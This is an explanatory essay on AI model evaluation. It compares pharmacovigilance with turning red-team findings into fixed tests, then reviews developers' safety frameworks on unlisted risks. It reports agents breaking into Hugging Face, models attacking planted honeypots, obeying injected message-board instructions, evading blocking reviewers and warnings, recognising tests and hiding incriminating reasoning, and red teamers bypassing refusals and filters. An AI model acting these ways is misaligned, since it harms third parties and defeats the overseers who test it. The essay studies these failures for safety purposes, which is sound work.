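Before a company gives a new medicine to people, regulators want to know whether it might stop their hearts or their breathing. The international standard is S7A, a guideline from the body now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together regulators and drug companies. The ICH adopted it in 2000. It names three systems that keep a person alive from minute to minute, and asks companies to study a drug's effects on each before the first human trial:

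- the heart and circulation, including blood pressure, heart rate and the heart's electrical activity
- breathing, including its rate
- the brain and nerves, including movement, coordination, reflexes and body temperature

Most of this work uses animals. If the results or the drug's chemistry raise concerns, the guideline calls for further studies, which may cover other organs such as the kidneys or gut.

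This is close to threat-model-driven assessment, except that regulators don't need to know how a drug might cause the harm, because a fall in blood pressure is worrying whatever the mechanism. AI evaluators could likewise design some of their tests to check whether a model can reach a harmful outcome by any route.

Human trials come next, but they are usually too small to reveal rare effects. By the rule of three, a trial of 3,000 people in which nobody has a particular reaction shows only that the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If a million people later take the drug, 1,000 of them could still have the reaction.

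Regulators therefore keep watching for side effects after a drug goes on sale. Britain's Yellow Card scheme, set up in 1964 after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, collects reports of suspected reactions, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a similar system. Doctors and patients can report anything they suspect, including reactions nobody has linked to the drug before. They don't have to prove the drug was the cause.

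#### Finding a signal in the reports

Regulators can't tell from the reports alone how common a reaction is, because they don't know how many cases go unreported and often have only a rough idea of how many people took the drug. They can instead use the *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR), which compares reports with other reports to show whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug.

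Here are some invented counts for a new heartburn drug:

| | Reports of disturbed heart rhythm | Reports of other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 12 | 388 | 400 |
| All other drugs | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

If a and b are the first two numbers in the top row, and c and d are the two below them, the formula is:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

Disturbed heart rhythm accounts for 3% of the new drug's reports (12 of 400) and 0.5% of the reports about other drugs, so the PRR is 6.

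Stephen Evans, Patrick Waller and Suzie Davis described the method in 2001, using Yellow Card data. They treated a result as a signal if there were at least three reports, the PRR was at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic was at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the count is from what chance would produce. If the new drug were like the others, about two of its 400 reports would concern heart rhythm. In fact 12 of them do, which gives a chi-squared above 40.

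They applied this rule to 15 new drugs and got 481 signals. Of these, 70% were already known side effects, and another 13% probably came from the patients' illnesses. The remaining 17%, or about 80 signals, needed further investigation. The method therefore reduced a huge number of reports to a list that experts could work through.

A PRR of 6 doesn't mean that the drug makes the reaction six times as likely, because a newspaper story about heart problems could prompt a burst of reports. Many reports about one drug can also hide a real danger from another. Suppose another drug, already known to disturb heart rhythm, added 1,000 reports of that reaction to the bottom row. The new drug's PRR would fall from 6 to about 2, although nothing about the drug had changed.

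#### From reports to studies: cisapride

The FDA approved cisapride, sold in the United States as Propulsid, in 1993 to treat night-time heartburn. Within three years the agency had received dozens of reports of patients with a dangerous heart rhythm disturbance or the electrical changes that can lead to it. Many of these patients were also taking antibiotics or antifungal drugs that slow the breakdown of cisapride in the body. People noticed this pattern by reading reports, before the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) came into use.

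The reports gave researchers something specific to test. In 1997, laboratory studies showed that cisapride blocks hERG, a channel that lets potassium out of heart muscle cells and so helps the heart reset between beats. This explained how cisapride, a heartburn drug, could disturb the heart, and why other drugs that raised its level in the blood made the effect worse.

A study of patients was less conclusive. In 1999, Alexander Walker and colleagues reported no clear increase in serious heart rhythm problems in the records of more than 36,000 people in Britain and Canada who had taken cisapride. But such problems are so rare that even a study this large could not rule out an increase, and anyone who relied on it alone might have dismissed a real danger.

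Warnings didn't solve the problem. In 1998 the FDA strengthened cisapride's label and wrote to doctors about patients who shouldn't take it. Walter Smalley and colleagues found that the share of users who shouldn't have been taking the drug fell by only two percentage points at each of three sites, from 26%, 30% and 60% in the year before to 24%, 28% and 58% in the year after. By the end of 1999 the FDA had received 341 reports of heart rhythm abnormalities in people taking cisapride, 80 of whom had died. The manufacturer stopped general sales in the United States in July 2000. In 2005 the ICH adopted another guideline, S7B, which asks companies to test new drugs for this kind of effect.

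#### Learning after release

AI developers could copy much of this system. A company could collect user complaints about any kind of harm, then check whether one kind, such as encouragement of self-harm, makes up a larger share of complaints about its new model than about its other models. A much larger share would justify a controlled test. This method would suit harms that build up across many conversations, such as flattery by the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew within days of its release.

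The comparison with drug safety is weaker when people don't know that something has gone wrong or won't report it. A patient who collapses usually sees a doctor, who can ask about medicines. But a person may never realise that a chatbot has subtly misled them, and a criminal who gets useful help from a model has good reason not to report it. Developers can search their own records for such cases, but not when the model runs on someone else's computer.

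Reports also take time to accumulate, and a drug stays the same while they do. The cisapride on sale in 1999 was the same chemical the FDA approved in 1993, so every report added to the evidence about it. Developers often replace or change AI models within months, so old reports may be a poor guide to the current version.

The biggest difference is how much harm can occur before anyone responds. Drug regulators accept that some patients will suffer unforeseen side effects, because the medicine helps many others and each case harms one person. The usual rule for a PRR signal requires at least three reports. The harms that Shevlane and colleagues had in mind involve tens of thousands of deaths, so even one report would come too late. Withdrawing a model may not help either, because its developer can't recall downloaded copies the way a pharmacy can return unsold pills.

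## How exploration is turned into fixed tests

When a tester finds an unexpected ability in an AI model, the developer tries to build a standard test for it that can run on every later model. Drug regulators similarly turned a surprise into a standard test after cisapride, though AI developers ideally do this before release.

The whole process has seven steps, shown here with an invented example:

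1. **Probe freely.** A microbiologist spends a week with a new model and notices that it can tell from a photo why a cell culture died.
2. **Reproduce the result.** She tries other photos in fresh sessions to rule out a lucky guess.
3. **State the harm.** Beginners who try to grow a pathogen often fail because they can't tell what went wrong. A model that can tell them removes that obstacle.
4. **Write a task and a scoring rule.** The model sees 100 photos of failed cultures and gets a point for each correct diagnosis.
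5. **Set a reference level.** Experienced biologists and beginners take the same test.
6. **Automate it.** A script runs the test on each new model, and a judge model marks the answers.
7. **Explore again.** Once the test is saturated, the microbiologist goes back to probing.

The Frontier Model Forum (2023), an industry group of large AI developers, described a shorter version of this loop, in which developers use red teaming to set priorities for large-scale measurement and rerun the tests after adding safeguards. Real projects tend to skip steps or start in the middle.

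### Anthropic's biology and election tests

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes six months of work in which biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information out of the company's model. They used a private interface without the usual monitoring and learned to get around the model's refusals.

This project began with step 3. Before probing the model, Anthropic and the experts defined threat models that specified which information is dangerous, how someone would combine it, and how accurate and frequent the model's help would have to be. They reasoned that a single alarming answer does little for an attacker, who needs a long series of correct ones. The experts then probed the model freely, but only for harms they had already described.

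The experts found that the model sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level. This was rare in most areas but not all, and larger models did better. Anthropic built quantitative tests from the work and wanted more of them to run automatically. It kept the details secret because they were sensitive, so outsiders can't judge how much of the experts' findings ended up in the tests.

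Later results from Anthropic show why the reference level matters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet approached the human baseline on a benchmark of biology research tasks and beat it on some of them. In a small controlled study, novices with the model did somewhat better than novices without it, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. The experts who red-teamed the model disagreed about how much it had improved. The benchmark alone would have made the model seem more dangerous than the slower controlled study and red-teaming suggested.

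Anthropic has been more open about elections, a less dangerous subject. Its *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024) follows one set of findings nearly all the way from exploration to fixed tests. Outside specialists first asked Claude questions a voter might ask, such as which forms of identification Ohio accepts, and then tried to misuse it. They ran each prompt several times and wrote down the correct or preferred answer. An early version of Claude sometimes gave outdated rules for registering to vote.

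Anthropic then showed a language model a few of the experts' questions and had it write hundreds more in the same format. One resulting test had over 700 questions about running elections in the European Union. When staff checked 64 of them at random, 89% were relevant extensions of the experts' work, which implies that roughly 75 of the full set were not. Anthropic relies on the large number of questions to offset this. A large number does offset random noise, but if the irrelevant questions are easier than the others, adding more questions won't correct the score.

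Anthropic used the tests to check its fixes. Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic had trained to point people to authoritative sources, did so 10.4% more often than Claude 2. The two models differ in many other ways, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of the gain came from that training. Anthropic was still running election tests in 2026.

### What OpenAI built from its red teamers' findings

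According to Ahmad and colleagues, before OpenAI turns red teamers' findings into tests, staff check whether an existing policy covers each example. If none does, they have to decide whether to write a new policy or change what they want the model to do. A strange ability that breaks no rule could easily stall at this point, because nobody has yet decided what a bad score would be.

Red teamers with an open brief found gaps in the image generator DALL-E 3 involving misleading images, sexual content and pictures of self-harm. OpenAI chose some of these for automated tests and had GPT-4 write many variations on the red teamers' prompts. A language model turns each user's prompt into the request that DALL-E 3 receives, so a GPT-4 classifier checked whether that model had refused each bad prompt or sufficiently rewritten it.

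The classifier ran before DALL-E 3 generated an image, so it could miss an innocent-sounding request that produced a harmful picture. Red teamers had already found such a weakness in an earlier DALL-E system, where "visual synonyms" got past the defences against sexual images.

One test of GPT-4 covered a broader ability than the finding that prompted it. Red teamers noticed that the model could convert text into and out of Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Anyone can reverse Base64, so this was hardly alarming in itself. OpenAI then tested whether GPT-4 could encrypt or compress a passage so that another model could recover it. Presumably the worry was that models might exchange messages people couldn't read, though Ahmad and colleagues don't say so.

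### Bloom, which starts from a named behaviour

Bloom is a free tool that automates most of the work after step 3. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, recommend using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure how common it is. The researcher writes a *seed*, a file that describes the behaviour and can include example transcripts. Bloom then works in four stages:

1. One model studies the description and works out what the researcher wants to measure.
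2. A model invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out, each with a simulated user and a setting.
3. A model acts out every scenario with the tested model, playing the user and making up the output of any tools.
4. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a further model summarises the whole set.

The main measure is the *elicitation rate*, the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to compare 16 models on four behaviours, including sabotage when instructed and a bias towards the model's own interests. Designing, refining and generating the four tests took a few days.

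To test whether Bloom's scores were meaningful, the researchers gave Claude models hidden instructions to behave oddly, with a different behavior for each of ten versions, and compared each version with an ordinary model. The scores distinguished the two in nine cases. The exception was self-promotion, where the researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one.

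They also scored 40 transcripts by hand. The rank correlation between their scores and those of the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, was 0.86, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Forty is a small sample, and they had refined the judge's instructions by studying mistakes made by Opus 4.1 and another Claude model.

A bigger difficulty is that the score depends on which model acts out the scenarios. One of the ten oddities was a tendency to become increasingly peppy. When GPT-5 played the user, the altered and ordinary models scored only about 1 point apart, compared with about 6 points when other models played the user. A developer that upgraded its testing model between releases could mistake the resulting change in score for an improvement in the model being tested. Gupta and colleagues therefore want every Bloom result published with its seed.

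Like Petri, Bloom invents the tools' output, so it measures propensities and not capabilities.

### A break-in becomes a test

The clearest example from 2026 began in July, when OpenAI's agents accidentally broke into Hugging Face. Less than seven weeks later, the GPT-6 Astra system card included results from a new test that OpenAI had written after the break-in.

OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second secret string as bait, called a *honeypot*, outside the target, in the system that runs the test. Reaching it takes about as much skill as solving an easier ExploitGym problem, so a model can't do it by accident. A model that respects the limits of its task should leave the bait alone however often it fails at the real problem.

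At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the bait 55.4% of the time. OpenAI's launch announcement gives 48%, presumably under different settings. Astra never mounted a substantial attack, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of its attempts. The test needed no human baseline, because any attack on the bait counts as a failure.

OpenAI also wrote a test about the message boards, in which an agent with a browsing task finds a simulated board full of instructions to do improper things, such as disclosing private information. Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time, and Astra never did. On 22 September, less than three weeks after publishing the card, OpenAI revised some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions. Rerunning the older model was worthwhile because scores on the revised tests can't be compared with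 scores on the originals.

Attacks that get past a model's refusals are turned into fixed tests more routinely. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes *regression tests*, which check that attacks found in earlier rounds no longer work, alongside new rounds of automated red teaming. OpenAI also dropped two tests of hidden malicious instructions because recent models had saturated them, and it built a newer set of safety tests around real conversations that its existing models were still handling badly.

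### Running fixed tests and searching every transcript

Evaluators can also start with a fixed test and then explore the transcripts for behaviour that the score doesn't measure. Transluce's Docent and Meridian Labs' Inspect Scout are tools for doing this. An evaluator writes a question, such as whether the agent tried to reach a machine outside its task, and a language model answers it for each transcript.

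AISI reviewed the 122 runs from its July hacking exercise using automated scanning and expert reading. OpenAI did a similar but larger review, starting from its own employees' coding tasks rather than a hacking test. It replayed more than 54,000 of these tasks with Astra in place of the original model and labelled the transcripts for misbehaviour. Astra received about 53% fewer flags than Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

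#### How often the search is wrong

The error rate of such tools depends on the question, the model reading the transcript and the model that wrote it. For example, Anthropic's monitor caught far more of Mythos 5's actions when the monitor could not read Mythos 5's reasoning.

OpenAI's count of flags has a related weakness because its labels relied on the model's written reasoning. The same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in that reasoning, so some of the 53% fall could reflect misbehaviour that the labels missed.

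False alarms matter more as the behaviour becomes rarer. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. On a set like AISI's, with 10 bad runs out of 122, it would flag 9 bad runs and about 6 harmless ones, and someone could read all 15 in a few days. On a million transcripts with 10 bad ones, it would still flag 9 bad ones, but also about 50,000 harmless ones. This is why Anthropic had Claude recheck the transcripts that its first scan flagged.

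Finding out what a scanner misses is harder. Reading a random sample of the transcripts it passed helps only with common problems. By the rule of three, even if a sample of 300 contains no bad transcripts, there could still be about 10,000 in a million. A better check is to add transcripts that are known to be bad and count how many the scanner catches. Evaluators now have a supply of these from the summer's incidents, though a scanner tuned on them may mainly catch similar incidents.

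#### What changed after the summer

AISI is auditing its past evaluations for behaviour that nobody noticed at the time. It is also introducing finer controls on internet access and monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a test. OpenAI's internal monitoring of Astra can page staff who can stop a run, and the company has added alignment tests before any wider internal use of the models.

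AISI and OpenAI treat impossible tasks differently. AISI is adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, because some of the agents that misbehaved believed theirs could not. OpenAI's honeypot test deliberately uses problems that may have no solution. Both choices suit their purpose, because a broken task adds nothing to a test of hacking skill, but a test of restraint needs a model that is stuck. If evaluators repaired every faulty task and built no tests like OpenAI's, they would lose the conditions in which the worst behaviour of 2026 appeared.

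### Where information gets lost

#### The test is narrower than the finding

The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of cooperating agents, but the honeypot test covers only whether a model will attack two planted services. OpenAI warns that the result is limited evidence about other tasks.

The message-board test is also narrow because it gives the agent a finished board, whereas the agents in July invented theirs. OpenAI looked for that kind of initiative in the honeypot transcripts. Sol speculated about other agents and the possibility of contacting them in 43% of the sampled transcripts, and Astra did so in under 4%. OpenAI had also noticed agents working for the same user contacting one another inside its coding product, but none of the published measurements covers that.

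A test that anyone can repeat has to leave out some of the original finding. Developers can limit this loss by keeping the original transcripts and a plain description of what worried people, so that someone can later write a different test from the same finding. A test can still be broader than the observation behind it, as the GPT-4 encryption test was.

#### Training can remove the symptom

Once a developer has a test, it will want its model to score better. If it trains the model on situations that closely resemble the test, the model may learn to behave well in those situations but keep the tendency the test was meant to detect everywhere else.

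OpenAI says it built no honeypot situations for Astra's training, although it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions when they came up in other tasks. Astra's results on several tests give some idea of how far the improvement extends.

| What the model did wrong | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the bait in a hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
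| Tried to get round a reviewer that had blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in workplace software | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI wrote the tests about blocked commands and warnings after it had finished training Astra, so it couldn't have trained Astra on them. Astra improved on both, which suggests a real change in behaviour. Failures fell to zero on the two tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident but remained in everyday work. This difference could mean that OpenAI fixed the embarrassing cases and only reduced the rest, but it could also reflect what each test counts as a failure. Attacking the bait takes sustained effort, whereas a model can fail the warnings test by trying a slightly different way to open a file.

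Astra may also have recognised the honeypot as a test, since it wrote about how it would be graded in about half of its runs. When AISI tested Astra in simulated environments, the model took malicious actions in up to 12% of runs where it was unclear whether using the internet was allowed. Astra probably is better behaved than Sol, but its zero on the honeypot test exaggerates the difference.

Experimental evidence suggests that fixes can generalise. Anthropic had Claude work as an automated researcher on ten alignment failures, looking for training methods that improved a target benchmark for each. The best methods also worked on benchmarks Claude hadn't been given, in Petri's improvised conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

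Anthropic could tell only because it had held some tests back, and other developers can also hold tests back. OpenAI does this in its fixed set of attacks on Astra's refusals, where half the attacks came from an attacker model that was not used in training. Holding back whole kinds of test is safer than holding back individual questions, because a model that has learned the style of a test may do well on questions it has never seen.

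#### Experts look where they expect danger

OpenAI staff choose the initial subjects for red teamers to cover, based on early test results and known problem areas. For GPT-4, they prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and attempts by the model to gain power. Ahmad and colleagues say that outside experts can broaden the list, but specialists still tend to overlook risks outside their own fields.

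Automation then repeats the choice of subjects across many questions. Anthropic's 700 election questions were useful because they resembled the experts' questions, but that resemblance also meant they couldn't reveal a problem on a subject the experts had never raised. A large test can therefore look far more thorough than the few conversations it was based on.

Models can widen the search by generating many conversations for people to follow up. Faculty's *Beyond manual red teaming* describes the company's tool for this, ARES, which lets an expert take over any conversation at any point. Faculty tried it with seven biologists, too few for firm conclusions about how much more they covered. Experts still choose which conversations to follow, so the tool may do more to reduce the work of searching than to find what they would overlook.

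### Dividing the budget

No developer appears to have published a numerical rule for dividing resources between exploration and fixed tests. Ahmad and colleagues describe the choice for each subject as depending on how mature the existing tests are and how much people trust them. That favours exploration for a new ability such as real-time speech, and fixed tests for one that developers have measured for years.

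According to OpenTrain AI's *AI Red Teaming as an Evaluation Data Problem*, Microsoft recommends starting with open-ended testing and then running guided rounds from a list of harms that grows as testers find more. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) orders planned tests by cost. A developer first compares a new model with an older, acceptable one on cheap benchmarks. If the results are inconclusive, it tests the model for the particular skill that attackers lack, and then it may have novices simulate part of an attack with and without the model.

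This reserves resource-intensive work for the models that seem to need it. But, as the Forum acknowledges, a model can match its predecessor on general benchmarks and still have improved sharply in one narrow field. A developer that stopped after the initial comparison would miss that improvement, so developers should do some open-ended exploration whatever the early scores are.

Whether to automate a finding is partly a question of arithmetic. Suppose repeating a set of expert probes by hand takes E hours per model, while an automated version takes B hours to build and r hours to run and check. Over m models, automation saves time if:

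m(E − r) > B

If E is 150 hours, about what Anthropic's biology project needed, and a test takes 400 hours to build and 10 to run on each model, automation saves time overall from the third model onward. If the test is saturated after two models, the developer has spent 120 hours more than exploration would have taken. This is a real risk when models improve as fast as they did in 2026, so tests that take little time to build are better suited to abilities that are changing rapidly.

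The formula leaves out the surprises that experts find when they repeat their probes by hand. To make up for that, a developer could put the hours saved by the test back into exploration. In this example, that is 140 hours per model once the test has saved as many hours as it took to create. Ahmad and colleagues similarly argue for automated red teaming because it lets people spend their time where it is most valuable.

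After that, results are a better guide than a fixed percentage. When new models all get nearly the same score on a test, the developer learns very little from running it again, and the money should go to exploration. When exploratory sessions keep finding serious problems that nobody has measured, the developer needs more people writing tests. The earlier 80/20 split is a reasonable starting point for a developer whose planned tests already cover the named harms well, but one with a new kind of model and few tests it trusts should start with a much larger share for exploration.

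## What safety frameworks and laws say about unlisted risks

Exploration may turn up an *unlisted risk*, meaning one that isn't covered by any threat model or framework category in use. Developers attach their firmest promises, such as withholding a model, to capability thresholds in named categories, so those promises don't apply to a new risk until it is listed. Frameworks and laws differ in how a risk gets listed and who has to act until then.

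### OpenAI's search for "unknown unknowns"

In December 2023, OpenAI made an unusually explicit promise to look for unlisted risks. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* named four categories of catastrophic risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company said this list was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised a continual process for finding and analysing categories that nobody yet knew about. In a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, OpenAI's Aleksander Madry described these as risks "that we might not yet realize we should be tracking".

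OpenAI's process for identifying unlisted risks would draw on new research and on misuse the company had observed. If OpenAI found a serious risk, it would decide whether to add a category and how to define its levels. An internal Safety Advisory Group would oversee the assessment of new risks and maintain a fast-track process for emergencies.

OpenAI also hoped the four categories would catch many dangers it hadn't described. It had looked for the smallest set of "tripwires" that any catastrophic scenario it could reasonably envision would have to cross. For example, a model that copied itself off the company's servers would cross the autonomy tripwire whatever it did next. This is a sensible way to cover many harms with few tests, but it fails for scenarios OpenAI couldn't envision.

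OpenAI's promise to search for unknown unknowns had few consequences. Its rules barred it from releasing a model that scored above "medium" in any tracked category after safeguards, and from further developing one that scored above "high". The framework set no risk levels for unknown unknowns, so a newly noticed risk couldn't trigger either rule until OpenAI made it a tracked category. The company's leaders could still hold a model back, but the framework didn't require them to.

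As part of this work, OpenAI held a public competition on preventing catastrophic misuse, described in its *Frontier risk and preparedness*. It offered $25,000 in credits for using its models to each of up to ten top entries. The company wanted to identify less obvious areas of concern and to recruit staff. Such a competition is useful for bringing in outsiders' ideas, but it depends on somebody imagining the danger.

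### Five criteria for a place on the list

OpenAI dropped the explicit search for unknown unknowns from version 2 of the framework, dated April 2025. In its place, OpenAI set five criteria that a risk must meet before the company tracks it:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** the company can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
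- **Severe:** a plausible threat model leads to harm on the scale that OpenAI defines as severe.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those skills using the tools available in, for example, 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could prevent it once it is under way.

An unlisted risk will rarely meet the second criterion, and it can't meet the first or third because nobody has yet described the path to harm. For example, the hypothetical microbiologist noticed that a model could tell from a photo why a cell culture had died. Her finding wouldn't qualify until someone had connected it to growing pathogens and shown that a test could measure it.

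The criteria also exclude some harms that people have anticipated. OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological risks, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It removed persuasion because it judged that the risks didn't fit its definition of severe harm, and said it would handle them through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. The fifth criterion rules out many slow harms. The excessive flattery in the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released that same month would have failed that criterion, because the company could and did withdraw the model.

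Three categories passed: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

#### A place for half-understood risks

OpenAI created a second list, called Research Categories, for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but don't meet all five criteria. It put five on the list:

- carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction
- sandbagging
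- surviving, replicating and acquiring resources independently
- undermining the safeguards placed on a model
- helping someone create a nuclear or radiological threat

For each one, OpenAI promises to develop threat models, improve the measurements and publish summaries where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews and considers whether to recommend changes to the framework.

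Some of these categories affect what OpenAI does even before it can measure them well. If a model may be sandbagging, the company can assume a cautious upper estimate of its ability. If OpenAI discovers that a model with High or Critical capabilities in a tracked category can undermine safeguards, the company must show that its protections would still work.

This improves on the 2023 version, which had no such intermediate stage. It lets the framework cover a vague worry while researchers work out whether it is serious. But somebody still has to notice the worry first, and version 2 has no equivalent of the earlier promise to keep looking.

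#### The objection to dropping the search

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI now deals with unknown unknowns by revising its framework once they become known. He thinks this misses the point of the earlier approach, which treated risks nobody had yet identified as a threat in their own right.

He is right that OpenAI dropped its 2023 commitment to keep searching for unknown risks. It now promises to review its tracked categories "periodically" or when it learns something significant. But the original commitment was weaker than his description suggests, because OpenAI assigned people to look for unknown risks without saying what level of unknown risk would stop a release.

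It is hard to see how the company could have written such a threshold. Any model might have a dangerous ability that nobody has thought of, so a rule against releasing models with unknown risks would forbid every release. A workable rule would have to cover how developers search for unknown risks. For example, it could require a minimum number of hours of exploration by people with specified expertise, and a decision about each serious finding before release.

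Version 2 of OpenAI's framework lets unexpected findings influence decisions to some extent. Staff must report noteworthy observations that affect how to interpret the test results, and the framework can apply to a minor update if the model's capabilities have increased unexpectedly. Both provisions help most when the surprise concerns a tracked category. An unexpected ability outside those categories could appear in a report without anyone having to act on it.

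### What OpenAI added in 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to accompany its Preparedness Framework. The new document explains how the company meets the requirements of California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

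OpenAI removed persuasion from one of its frameworks but added manipulation to the other 13 months later, probably because the EU code names it. The company still has no finished method for assessing manipulation and thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand. Most of its risk levels for loss of control are also provisional.

The new document sets a much lower bar for severity than the Preparedness Framework. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's monetary figure is hundreds of billions of dollars.

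OpenAI describes its method for identifying risks only in general terms, as a "holistic" process that draws on internal research, outside experts and government advice. Its plan for handling safety incidents is more concrete. The company may learn of a problem from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff then decide whether it counts as an incident, investigate its cause and extent, fix what they can, and report it to the authorities if legally required.

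Unlike a list of dangerous capabilities, this plan doesn't depend on anyone having predicted the problem. Like the reporting systems for drug side effects, it has the drawback that something usually has to go wrong first. OpenAI also promises to reassess the whole document at least once a year, taking into account incidents elsewhere in the industry.

#### Changes after the July break-in

On 18 August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Axios noted that most of that framework dated from 2023. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a third version of the framework by early December, but it has changed how it looks for problems.

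Until the summer, OpenAI hadn't monitored every training run and test in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all such reinforcement learning and evaluations with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive actions and attempts to defeat safeguards. If a breach of a critical security boundary is likely, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

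These detectors respond to suspicious behavior whatever harm it might lead to, so they could catch a danger that no framework category mentions. They are less suited to detecting an ability that shows up only in text. For example, a model could come up with a new way to make a toxin during a chemistry test without stealing data or breaking out of its test environment.

In September OpenAI added a voluntary process for disclosing *misalignment*, which broadly means behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company was also introducing a new way to raise safety issues internally. Surprises can therefore be reported even if they fit no category.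 But the disclosure process covers propensities, so it would be poorly suited to reporting that a well-behaved model had a dangerous new skill.

OpenAI also searches past ChatGPT conversations without choosing a type of misbehaviour in advance. AI judges find conversations in which the user's mood worsened, assess whether something ChatGPT did wrong might explain the change, and group the results by theme. This signal is crude, and it would miss cases where ChatGPT helped with a crime and the user was pleased, but it could reveal a new kind of everyday failure.

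OpenAI's November paper *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the company's protections from isolated research environments through internal use to public release, and then how it handles incidents. OpenAI now has several ways to notice unlisted problems, but it introduced most of them after the framework that contains its main promises about severe harm.

### Other developers' lists

Anthropic released version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The company now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, explaining how its models' capabilities, its threat models and its safeguards fit together. Its list of concerns includes sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily and give wide access. The reports give staff a regular opportunity to add a threat model, but someone must already have found a reason to add it.

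Google DeepMind bases its Frontier Safety Framework on "critical capability levels". In version 3, from September 2025, it derives them by analysing the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and determining the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so. Of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues reviewed, only Google DeepMind's covered all four areas they looked for: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and the automation of AI research. The framework also covers *instrumental reasoning*, which here means a model's ability to understand its situation and act stealthily enough to undermine human control.

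A broad list covers more risks, but only those that someone foresaw. Google DeepMind leaves itself a lot of discretion. Stelling and colleagues marked it down for wording such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

The Meta framework they assessed instead started with catastrophic outcomes and worked backwards to the scenarios and causal paths that could produce them. This helps with unlisted risks because a newly discovered path can go under an existing outcome without a new category. For example, if a model found a new way to take over a company's network, Meta could treat it as another path to an outcome already in its framework. The method helps little when the outcome itself is new.

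Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, went furthest in the other direction by excluding nuclear and radiological risks, along with self-replication. It considered the research on them immature and often lacking clear threat models. That is a reason not to set a precise threshold, but a poor reason to stop looking, since one would expect little research on a risk that people have only just noticed.

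### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion had a checklist. A company got 0% if its framework didn't mention the practice, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for limited information, and so on up to 100%. One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the four areas, and a second did it for the fourth. Two others then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

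One criterion was whether a company commits to a process, such as open-ended red teaming, for identifying unlisted risks. All twelve companies scored between 0% and 10%. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 indicated that red teaming might reveal new risks, and the chipmaker NVIDIA indicated that it might test for "emerging risks". None described a deliberate search for new categories of harm. No company scored above 10% on using red teamers' findings in its threat models either.

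Scores for risk identification as a whole were higher because they also covered known risks and modelling of how harm occurs. OpenAI led with 32%, followed by Anthropic with 26% and Meta with 23%. The median was 16%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 47%, but it would still have been weak on unknown risks, because no company had a good practice for identifying them.

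The results measure only written promises. For instance, Anthropic had described open-ended red teaming in 2022, but Stelling and colleagues didn't know whether the company still did it and gave credit only for what its framework contained. OpenAI's open-ended red teaming and Anthropic's use of Petri show that developers do explore. A score near zero is therefore poor evidence that a company never looks for unlisted risks.

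Outsiders couldn't hold a developer to exploratory testing that its framework doesn't promise. A developer in a hurry could skip that testing without breaking any commitment in the framework, whereas skipping a promised cybersecurity test would be a visible breach.

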